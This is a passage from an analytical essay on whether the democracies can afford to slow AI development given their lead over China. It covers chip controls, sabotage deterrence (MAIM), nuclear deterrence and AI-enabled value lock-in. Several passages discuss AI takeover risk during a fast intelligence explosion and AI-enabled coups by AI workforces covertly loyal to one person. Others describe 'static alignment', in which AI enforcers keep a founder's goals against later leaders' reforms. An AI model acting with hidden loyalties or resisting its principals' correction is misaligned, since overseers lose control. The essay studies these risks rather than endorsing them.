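Deliberate slowing costs more, though the amount varies in surprising ways. Lifland reports results from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has put off its next round of *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by six weeks. In the model this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research carries on. (Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher.)

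A waiting period, during which a developer may not use its new model for AI research, slows progress much more. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept in place throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lengthening the wait to 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delay can exceed the wait because each new generation of models has to wait before it can help build the next.

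These are medians from wide distributions, and the figures for the longer wait assume the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Real rules would probably have gaps, which would shorten the delay.

Moving fast can also cause delays. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided such accidents might lose little time overall. This is a fair argument for modest slowing, but the time saved wouldn't make up for a pause of several years.

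### Subtracting the delay from the lead

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and holds back alone. If the rival continues at the same speed, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month.

If a democracy held back, its authoritarian rival might slow down too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the right question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. Published methods also help. If American progress slows, China has less to copy.

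Let *L* again be the lead, *D* the delay, and *s* the share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader's. The remaining lead is *L* − (1 − *s*) × *D*. The lead shrinks by the full delay if *s* is zero, because the rival keeps its pace, and by half the delay if *s* is one half. The table uses a six-month lead and the longest delay in each of the ranges above.

| What the leader does | Delay | Rival keeps its pace | Half the rival's progress depends on the leader |
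|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts rules that add 2 per cent to training costs | Under a week | About 6 months ahead | About 6 months ahead |
| Waits 14 days with each new model | 1 month | 5 months ahead | 5½ months ahead |
| Waits 60 to 90 days with each new model | 5 months | 1 month ahead | 3½ months ahead |
| Pauses for a year | 12 months | 6 months behind | Level |
| Pauses for three years | 36 months | 30 months behind | 12 months behind |

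The options in the first two rows preserve the lead on any current estimate of its size. The third is borderline. If the lead is closer to Raschka's estimate of three months than to six, a 60-to-90-day wait leaves the democracies two months behind a rival that keeps its pace, but half a month ahead of one that slows. A one-year pause loses the lead in most of the calculations, and a three-year pause loses it even if the lead is twelve months and half the rival's progress depends on the leader's.

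The objection is right about a long pause by one side but wrong about most of the rules governments have debated. People who call any safety law a gift to China treat a delay of days as if it were a delay of years. Some supporters of restraint make the opposite mistake, assuming that because the lead would survive a four-week delay, it would also survive a pause of several years. Lifland thinks the risk requires many years of slowing, but accepts that the American lead is far too short to cover them.

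The last column depends on *s*, and the value of one half is only an illustration. Estimates of how much distillation matters vary by source. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said laboratories use it to avoid building their own supply of training data. Ding's answer is weak because he mostly questions whether a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books should be complaining, which has no bearing on how much the copying helps.

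The formula also leaves out some effects of timing. If the leader slows down, a follower six months behind wouldn't slow down immediately, because it would still have six months' worth of stronger models to learn from. But it would have less to copy as it caught up, and nothing once it drew level, so overtaking would be harder than catching up. A rival that depends on the leader would therefore probably close much of the gap quickly and the rest more slowly.

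Theft would change the result more than either of these. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a finished model or the methods behind it, and says that the laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state. If China can steal each advance soon after the laboratories make it, pressing on doesn't secure the lead either. A delay used to improve security could then protect more of the lead than it gives up.

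### Can chip controls make the lead longer?

A longer American lead would allow more restraint, and limiting China's access to advanced chips is the obvious way to get one. Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington also let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China, America would add about twice as much.

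On Alexander's scale, cutting the US compute advantage over China from tenfold to twofold would shorten the US lead by 8 to 17 months, about 80 times as much as the safety rules would. He notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules say they fear losing to China but have supported selling it chips.

For years American controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies could rent them abroad. A US rule addressing this took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely.

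The sawtooth gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose Moonshot's models come out two months behind the leader and six months apart. The lag grows from two months to eight before each new release, and averages five. With a year between releases, it grows to fourteen months and averages eight. The average lag would therefore be three months longer, or more if the new models also came out further behind. That would make the 60-to-90-day wait fairly comfortable rather than a close call. But this relies on one company's reported expectation about a rule that is a few weeks old, and smuggling could reduce the effect.

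The leader's larger supply of chips would also help it if its models were no longer ahead. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If their models were equally capable, that might make the American laboratory's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A country that had used its whole lead on safety could still match its rival's pace with part of its chips, or use more of them to move ahead again.

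Parrack's plan works only while the advantage in chips holds and Chinese laboratories stay separate. American compute is split among several companies. If five of them shared 72 per cent of the world's total equally, each would have about 14 per cent, not far above the 10 per cent that China could in principle put into a single project. CSIS's warning about concentration is therefore the most serious objection to the plan.

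Chip controls have drawbacks as well. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames them for large losses in the chip industry, for Chinese bans on exports of critical minerals, and for blocking agreement on AI safety. It also warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from, if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Ding accepts that the controls might be worth it but wants their supporters to admit that the controls make cooperation harder. He adds that the controls could push China to build its own chip industry sooner, which matters more if AI takes ten years to change the balance of power than if it takes two.

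The main factual dispute is how soon China could make enough advanced chips of its own. Anthropic sees little evidence that it is close. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the best chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing tiny circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built. It expected SMIC, China's main chipmaker, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Alexander thinks China will probably solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that America could use its advantages to "lock in" the lead. These views are compatible. Controls can probably give America extra months for the rest of this decade, but a government planning a ten-year pause could not count on them for the whole period.

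### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputes the assumption behind all these calculations that China is competing as hard as it can for the same goal. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, and he fears that Americans who insist there is a race may start one.

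China's published plans fit his view. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes national programmes to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. Alexander calls the strategy "fast follow". He says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, accepts that its models will be a year or two behind until then, and hopes to win by using AI more widely. He argues that leaders who believed in superintelligence would worry more about that gap, since robots and drones would be of little use against a rival that has it.

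The heads of some Chinese companies think differently. Alexander makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's conference in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years. But a company's ambition is not a state programme, and chief executives have an incentive to impress investors.

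China's military is also interested in AI. The Cairo Review says that China's leading AI companies are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces, while Anthropic reports that the army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both can be true, since an army can use a civilian company's product. But this use fits a fast-follow strategy and doesn't show that anyone is trying to build superintelligence.

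The more sceptical accounts may be out of date. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Alexander were writing in 2025, before the events most likely to change minds in Beijing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. A Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Alarm like this could lead China to race for the lead instead of following, but one analyst's reaction is weak evidence about the leadership. An order to pool the country's chips in one laboratory would be much stronger evidence.

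If China is mainly a follower, a short pause would give up even less of the lead than the fixed-pace column of the table suggests, because a follower tends to slow when there is less to follow. A pause of several years would preserve the lead only if China remained a follower throughout, even as the leader told the world that the next step was powerful enough to be worth stopping for. Beijing could change its mind about superintelligence in a month, but building the chip factories would take much longer, so a count of China's chips is a more reliable guide to how long a government can safely hold back than a guess at China's intentions.

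## Would a lead turn into permanent rule?

Suppose the democracies have held back for too long, and China has the best AI in the world. The AI obeys the Chinese leadership, and no other country will match it for several months. China would still be far from permanent rule. It would have to turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals could stop it, and its rule would then have to survive the things that brought down earlier tyrannies, including the deaths of their founders.

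### From a few months to a decisive advantage

In most technologies, a six-month lead wouldn't let one country dominate the rest. The argument that AI is different depends on an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems research how to build better AI systems, which then do that research faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Each year, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold, better algorithms have cut the amount needed for a given result by about two thirds, and refinements after training have added perhaps another factor of three. Together, these gains are equivalent to training compute growing more than 30-fold a year. Once AI rivals the whole human research effort, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect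 a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

In those conditions a short lead could matter much more. Suppose one country automates AI research six months before its rival, and its research then runs ten times as fast. When the rival automates its own research six months later, the leader will be ahead by five years of progress at the old speed. With a three-month lead and a threefold speed-up, the gap would be only nine months of progress.

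Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety expect something closer to the large gap. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they argue that a country with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might escape nuclear retaliation. But they say most projections have an intelligence explosion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. At that pace, a rival six months behind could begin its own explosion before the leader's finished.

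*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines whether a lead in AI would let its holder dominate everyone else. Supporters of racing seem to assume that, at some level of capability, AI lets its owner dominate anyone even one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance may require a much bigger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. They think such a gap would be hard to open because further progress at the frontier may get more expensive, while followers can copy the leader.

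Rivals can also steal the leader's models. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level 5 means withstanding the most determined operations of a well-resourced state. In the example above, a rival that stole the leader's newest model in the fifth month would be behind only by the progress the leader had made since then. If China were leading, the thief would be a democratic country's intelligence service, which would probably have more chips than China to run the stolen model on.

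A fast intelligence explosion also makes it harder for the leader to stay in charge. To dominate, a person or group must keep control of the AI, and they have less time to check each generation if the next one arrives sooner. The conditions that would make a six-month lead decisive are therefore also the most likely to end in AI takeover.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts about dominance in a table of payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, its rival gets 0. Believers in dominance would give the lone racer 4, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 3 because dominance is uncertain. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, so racing is no longer the best choice in every case.

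They intend only the order of these numbers to matter, and the order depends on their judgement. But they seem to have made only half of the adjustment. If a lead is less likely to bring dominance, falling behind is also less terrible, so the loser's payoff should rise above 0. If it rose above 1, a country would do better to refrain from racing even if its rival raced. They don't claim this, and they take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race.

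### From designs to weapons

A weapon design has no military use until someone builds the weapon. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to produce in large numbers. A country six months ahead in design would have it in month 24, and a rival that manufactures at the same speed would have it in month 30. The leader would still have six months of superiority, but other countries would have two years to notice and respond. A rival that could produce the weapon in 15 months would have it first, in month 21.

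James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, writes in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that he thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient. That should worry the democracies, because China is the world's largest manufacturer and would be better placed than most countries to turn a lead in AI into a lead in weapons. It might gain a lead in weapons even if its AI were slightly behind.

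AI also affects how long the delay lasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect automated research to lead to explosive industrial growth, which would shorten the two years in the example. They also expect slower progress where research needs expensive or lengthy experiments. That probably includes weapons, since an army has to test them and train with them before relying on them.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

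Fearon argues mainly that superior AI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Until 1945, an attacker usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't forced North Korea to give up its nuclear programme.

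Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength. A government fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack or block nearly every weapon the rival launched. Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, it sinks all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, it still fails about one time in ten, and a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The attacker would also have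 to deal with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, without a realistic rehearsal.

Assuming that each submarine's risk of detection is independent favors the defender, though, because a discovery that made the oceans transparent would expose every submarine at once. Fearon relays a suggestion from his colleague Andrew Lim that the great powers could then keep their submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

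A perfect missile shield looks even harder to achieve. Attackers could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and Fearon sees no reason why a government couldn't do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia's worries about American missile defence have already contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

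Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he considers such powers fanciful. A more practical problem is that many of his countermeasures don't exist yet. If an intelligence explosion produced a way to find submarines within months, a country that needed three years to adapt would be vulnerable in the meantime. But the leading country would also need time to build the new sensors and weapons, and the submarines are already at sea. A lead of a few months would probably leave America's deterrent intact, although a lead of several years in fast-moving technology might not.

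Countries without nuclear weapons are less safe. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear deterrence is also weaker against gradual pressure. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but hardly to stop a series of small encroachments, none of which is worth a war. A country could lose much of its independence this way without being conquered.

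Goldstein and Salib argue in Lawfare that either AI leaves nuclear deterrence in place, and the winner of the race won't rule the world, or AI undermines deterrence, and the world is in grave danger whoever wins. Their argument is a good reason to protect deterrence, but it doesn't fully answer the authoritarian objection, because people could still reasonably care which government held such power.

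The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* predicts that deterrence won't stop the race itself, because states will see losing their sovereignty as worse than nuclear war. But a state that sees it that way can make a very credible nuclear threat. If the prediction is right, a dangerous race is more likely and successful world conquest is less likely.

### Would rivals let it happen?

A country that saw a rival approaching world domination would have a strong reason to interfere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, each side threatens to wreck the other's superintelligence project before it succeeds. A country might begin with covert sabotage, move on to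 open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage is realistic because leading projects need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They want governments to tell one another which activities would provoke sabotage, with fully autonomous AI research as the clearest case. They also want inspections, so that a system based at first on threats can develop into agreements each side can check.

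Critics doubt that a country could credibly threaten to attack a rival's AI projects, or would know when to do it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious point at which to attack.

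The number of targets may matter less than this suggests, because a saboteur only has to delay the leading project by six months to cancel a six-month lead. Corrupted training data or a damaged power supply might be enough. The saboteur would have to hit nearly everything only if the aim were to end the country's AI programme.

Poor intelligence is a harder problem for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague thresholds can still deter. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested this by taking down the American power grid. But a blackout is visible to everyone, while a rival's AI might cross the critical threshold inside a data centre without any outsider noticing.

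Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would have to spend heavily on protection, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This makes a bid for dominance slower and more expensive, which matters when the lead is short, but a determined government might accept the delay and expense.

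MAIM is also unlikely to work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving, so developers might eventually build dangerous systems without giant data centres. AI could also find and repair the weaknesses that saboteurs rely on. If missiles became the only way to stop a project, a state that was mistaken about what was happening inside one building could start a nuclear war.

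Some rivals might not want to interfere. If China is pursuing the fast-follow strategy described earlier, sabotage might only slow the work it hopes to copy, as Karl Mueller suggests in another chapter of the RAND collection.

MAIM matters to the authoritarian objection because democracies could use it too. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which wouldn't trust American promises to use superintelligence peacefully. A democracy that had fallen behind China would have just as much reason to worry, and many ways to act. America and its allies would still have large intelligence services, nuclear weapons and a strong position in the chip supply chain.

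An authoritarian lead would make it harder for democracies to use cyber intrusions or military attacks against the leader. The leader's AI would be better at finding intruders, and Chinese projects may be easier for their government to close off than American companies are. A democratic government would also have to decide, before it was too late, to attack a nuclear power over something its voters couldn't see. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times as fast.

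Preparation could make up for some of this. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever the pace of AI progress. A democracy that held back would be much safer if it took these steps.

### Why earlier tyrannies ended

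Even a regime that defeated all its rivals might not last. "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan for a book on global catastrophes, points out that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long (extracts he posted on Econlib, 2005). Nazi Germany ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

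Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. His explanation centres on succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before. But while freer countries exist, the regime must expose its future leaders to outside ideas or fall dangerously behind, and some of those leaders lose faith. In a later Econlib post (2010), he argues that Gorbachev's generation wasn't ruthless enough to keep power, and that Stalin in the same position would have killed a few million people and survived.

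The same post mentions Kim Jong Il as a tyrant still in power. He died the following year and his son took over, so a regime can survive a succession without advanced AI. In China, the Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but Deng reversed much of what Mao had wanted. A party can therefore rule for generations without value lock-in, which also requires its values to stay the same.

In 2008, before modern AI, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admitted on Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork. His explanation is more useful than the number because it lists weaknesses of totalitarian rule that AI might remove. He wrote, "Technologically, the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession."

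### What AI could change

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of a totalitarian regime's collapse. AI could weaken all three.

Advanced AI could help a ruler overcome resistance by replacing the people who enforce the ruler's orders. The robot soldiers Aschenbrenner describes would never refuse to fire on a crowd. Fearon cites a study of AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who warn of AI workforces loyal to a single person in ways that others can't easily detect. If AI also did most of the work in the economy, the ruler would no longer need the public's cooperation or labour, and a strike would lose its force.

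Someone still has to control the instructions that AI enforcers obey. If a rival or an engineer gets access to those instructions, an army of identical machines can change sides all at once, whereas a human army can split when its officers disagree. AI therefore protects a ruler from mass revolt but makes a small technical coup more dangerous. A successful plotter might be just as tyrannical as the old ruler.

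In the 2022 paper *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how a regime's values could also survive. People forget, reinterpret and rebel against what their parents taught them, but computers can copy information almost perfectly. Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted between checks. If a computer keeps three independent copies and goes with the majority, it gets that bit wrong about three times in a trillion. More copies would reduce errors further, and storing them in different places would protect against fires and earthquakes.

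People can read the same constitution differently two centuries later, so Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing digital minds that understand the original values, rather than only a text. When a new question came up, officials could consult a fresh copy that hadn't drifted. They could also reset working AI systems to earlier versions. On this basis, the paper argues that AI-run institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

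A founder might then want the static alignment described earlier, in which an AI keeps its principal's original goals even if the principal changes their mind. A later leader who tried to reform the system, as Deng Xiaoping did in China, would face police and an army that still served the founder's aims.

AI can solve the succession problem by carrying on the regime after its founder dies. Medical advances might also keep the founder alive for much longer. Either way, the regime would depend less on finding heirs who believed in it.

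AI would also ease Caplan's dilemma about outside ideas. The Soviet Union needed scientists and officials who knew how the West worked, and some of them came back with doubts about the Soviet system. A country whose AI did its research could keep up with its rivals while isolating most of its people. If no rivals were left, it wouldn't need to keep up, and no foreign army could overthrow it. This is why Caplan's greatest political worry was a move towards world government.

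The case for permanent rule depends on the AI being aligned well enough to keep the same values in circumstances nobody foresaw. Learning may change what the AI values, but without it the AI will eventually handle new problems badly. Resetting the AI often would limit changes to its values but also discard what it had learned. This seems a serious obstacle over a million years, but less of one over a century.

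The other condition Finnveden and his co-authors assume is that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and enabled it to defend itself. They show what such an institution could do, but don't claim that a country with a few months' lead in AI would be able to build one.

Holden Karnofsky, whose essays helped popularise the claim that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, later chose this lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes), he called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The mechanisms are plausible enough that nobody should count on tyranny to collapse by itself, but figures in the billions of years rest on theory alone.

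### Three outcomes that people often confuse

A dictator who can't be overthrown doesn't necessarily rule the world, though people who warn of authoritarian lock-in often move from one claim to the other. A third possible outcome is a world in which several powerful blocs all last indefinitely.

| Outcome | What it requires | How much the lead matters | What could still end it |
|---|---|---|---|
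| A regime is secure at home | AI that reliably obeys its rulers and polices the population | Little, because such AI works just as well if it arrives late | War, foreign influence or a technical coup |
| Entrenched blocs divide the world | Secure regimes and deterrents that still work | Some, because it may decide which bloc weaker countries join | Competition or war between blocs, or change inside one |
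| One regime rules everyone | A decisive strategic advantage, the will to use it and lasting control | A great deal | Internal failure, including loss of control over the AI |

Security at home is the easiest kind for a regime to achieve, and it doesn't depend on winning a race. If AI can make the Chinese Communist Party impossible to remove, it can do so whether the party gets it in 2028 or 2030. Pressing on with American AI development could prevent this only if America used its lead to overthrow the Chinese government or permanently deny it such AI. Faster American progress might even secure the party's rule sooner, since Chinese laboratories learn from American ones.

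If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the most likely result is a divided world in which the democracies survive. They would still compete with China and show people under its rule an alternative, which Caplan thought dangerous to totalitarian rule. A Chinese lead could still do great harm, especially to neighbours without a deterrent, and a weak country might spend centuries in a bloc it did not choose.

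The claim that restraint could let one regime fix the world's values for good would be fully true only if that regime ruled everyone. This outcome requires the most to go right for the regime. Its lead has to be large in capability and not just in months, its leader has to keep control of its AI, its rivals' deterrents and sabotage have to fail, and the system has to keep its founders' values. A very fast intelligence explosion would make several of these conditions more likely at once, so the chance of global rule isn't negligible. Without one, a lead of a few months looks much more likely to end in a divided world than in global rule.

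The regime also has to want to rule the world, and repression at home doesn't show that it does. North Korea is among the most repressive states, but its nuclear weapons make most sense as a way to keep the Kim family in power. Evidence of a wider aim would have to come from how a regime treats other countries, such as whether it makes territorial claims, forms military alliances or tries to change foreign governments.

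Fear could still lead a defensive regime to seek control abroad. If its leaders believed that any rival with superintelligence could destroy them, they might try to stop every other country from building it, which would mean controlling much of what those countries did. They might also see free societies abroad as a threat to obedience at home. A government with a decisive advantage could act on these fears far more easily than any earlier conqueror, so its present aims may not predict what it would do. Fear of a rival's superintelligence could also tempt a democracy to control other countries.

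## How bad would a locked-in authoritarian future be?

In his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Nick Bostrom lists four kinds of existential catastrophe, only one of which is extinction. Humanity might also permanently stop developing before it reaches *technological maturity*, when it has nearly all possible technology. It might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", which Bostrom calls a *flawed realisation*. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them.

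A permanent world dictatorship could be a flawed realisation, which is a future that is "irremediably" flawed, meaning that nobody could fix it later, and "dismally" flawed, meaning that it holds only a small part of the value it could have held. The regime doesn't have to be cruel to meet this definition. It could keep everybody healthy and fairly content for a billion years and still qualify, if a free civilisation would have achieved a hundred times as much.

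Supporters of the asymmetry therefore can't dismiss lock-in just because people would survive it. But Bostrom's category of "flawed realisation" is broad enough to include both a dull, contented empire and an endless prison camp, which few people would consider equally bad. Which of the two a Chinese lock-in would resemble depends on what its rulers would do once nobody could stop them.

### A comfortable dictatorship

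*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), an essay on a forum for effective altruists, is one of the few attempts to answer this question. OscarD takes a mostly utilitarian view and tentatively expects people under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to have fairly high welfare on average, but also expects that future to miss most of the possible value.

The first half of the argument is that the usual complaints about the Chinese Communist Party may matter less in the very long run. The party polices speech because it is afraid of losing power. If everybody knew that nobody could overthrow it, and tiny drones could stop any violent rebel, it might tolerate protest. Central planning has produced less innovation than markets, but a superintelligence might allocate resources about as well as a market. It would probably at least avoid another Great Leap Forward, the campaign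 that led to a famine in which tens of millions died. The essay also argues that the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would affect a tiny share of the trillions of people who might one day live, because nearly all of them would be culturally Han Chinese.

The argument about minorities is the weakest. One reason the essay gives for the small number of Uyghurs and Tibetans is that the state might have forcibly assimilated them. In that case, the persecution would count for little only because it had succeeded. A regime with total power could also find new groups to persecute. On free speech, OscarD concedes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, and that speech that can't change anything may not be worth much.

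The second half of the forecast is about moral progress. In recent centuries people have extended moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to some degree, animals. OscarD's impression is that most of these changes began in the West and reached authoritarian states later, if at all. If the best futures depend on moral ideas nobody has had yet, a country where a few leaders decide which ideas may spread probably won't find them. The loss could be enormous if, say, most future minds were digital and the official doctrine was that they didn't matter.

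OscarD sees the party's system of government, rather than Chinese culture, as the likely problem, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and does far better on liberalism and pluralism. OscarD also admits that America's factory farms are awful, so the West has hardly finished widening its moral concern.

### Who believes in eternal punishment?

One commenter countered that the ethical schools OscarD admires may be more common in the West, but so is the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. The commenter also feared that Western subcultures might break away after AGI arrives and set up space colonies under their own rules. They were torn, but thought they might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, despite their family's history with it.

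Someone who had helped to run a survey replied that the results showed the opposite. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the survey, which asked 3,082 adults in six countries how far they agreed with three statements about eternal punishment. One statement was that they would, if they could, build a system to inflict unending agony on people who deserved it.

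To be counted, respondents had to agree with a statement, choose "forever" from eleven options for how long the most evil people should suffer, and say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain for ever. Someone clicking at random would meet all these conditions for a given statement only about 4 per cent of the time, so random clicking can't explain most of the result.

It could still explain part of the difference between the countries. The researchers kept only 1,084 respondents, after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave percentages that added up to far more than 100. If the six countries had contributed equally, each would have had about 180 people, and the margin of error on a comparison between two of them would be around seven points, which is larger than the gap of about five between China and the United States.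 The researchers also recruited the Chinese and American groups through different websites, which can attract different people. Among Americans, 39 per cent of those on the site used for the main American sample called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 per cent of those on the site used in China.

Filtering out careless respondents also changed the results a lot. In the unfiltered data, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal agony, which alarmed one reader. That figure fell to 10 per cent after filtering. Even the careful respondents may have used an abstract question to express their disapproval of evil.

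The survey doesn't show that Chinese rule would be crueller, especially since ordinary Chinese people wouldn't control the AI. But if these percentages are roughly right, the number of people who share power could matter more than their nationality. Suppose a country picked its rulers at random from the public. The chance that a single ruler held this view would be about 12 per cent in America and 17 per cent in China. For a majority of a nine-person council, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent in America and 1 per cent in China. A real council would offer less protection, because real leaders aren't chosen at random and tend to promote people who agree with them.

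### American or Chinese AI?

A citizen of neither China nor the United States asked on LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ("USG" is the US government.) The best answers in America's favour were about correcting mistakes. American courts, journalists and voters can all constrain a leader, and elections would give the country a few chances to change direction while AI was transforming it. China's censorship makes it less likely that the rest of the world would hear about a dangerous accident. One reader objected that the top laboratories publish little in any country. That is a fair point about the companies, but an American employee who goes to the press is much more likely to see the story printed.

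Some commenters preferred China because they expected it to share the wealth. One thought that fair distribution mattered at least 100 times as much as free speech, and that American billionaires would keep what AI produced. Another replied that Xi Jinping has campaigned against inequality but also opposes "welfarism", his term for generous state benefits, and prefers to stimulate the economy by investing in strategic industries rather than helping consumers. American policy might change faster, because voters who lost their jobs to AI could elect a government that promised them an income.

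A better argument for China is that its leaders may see their system as right for China and let other countries keep theirs. Americans tend to believe their values are right for everyone, which could make them more eager to remake the world. This matters because global lock-in requires a government that wants to rule abroad. But it is awkward to permanently impose the doctrine that people should choose their own governments, even if countries have gone to war in its name.

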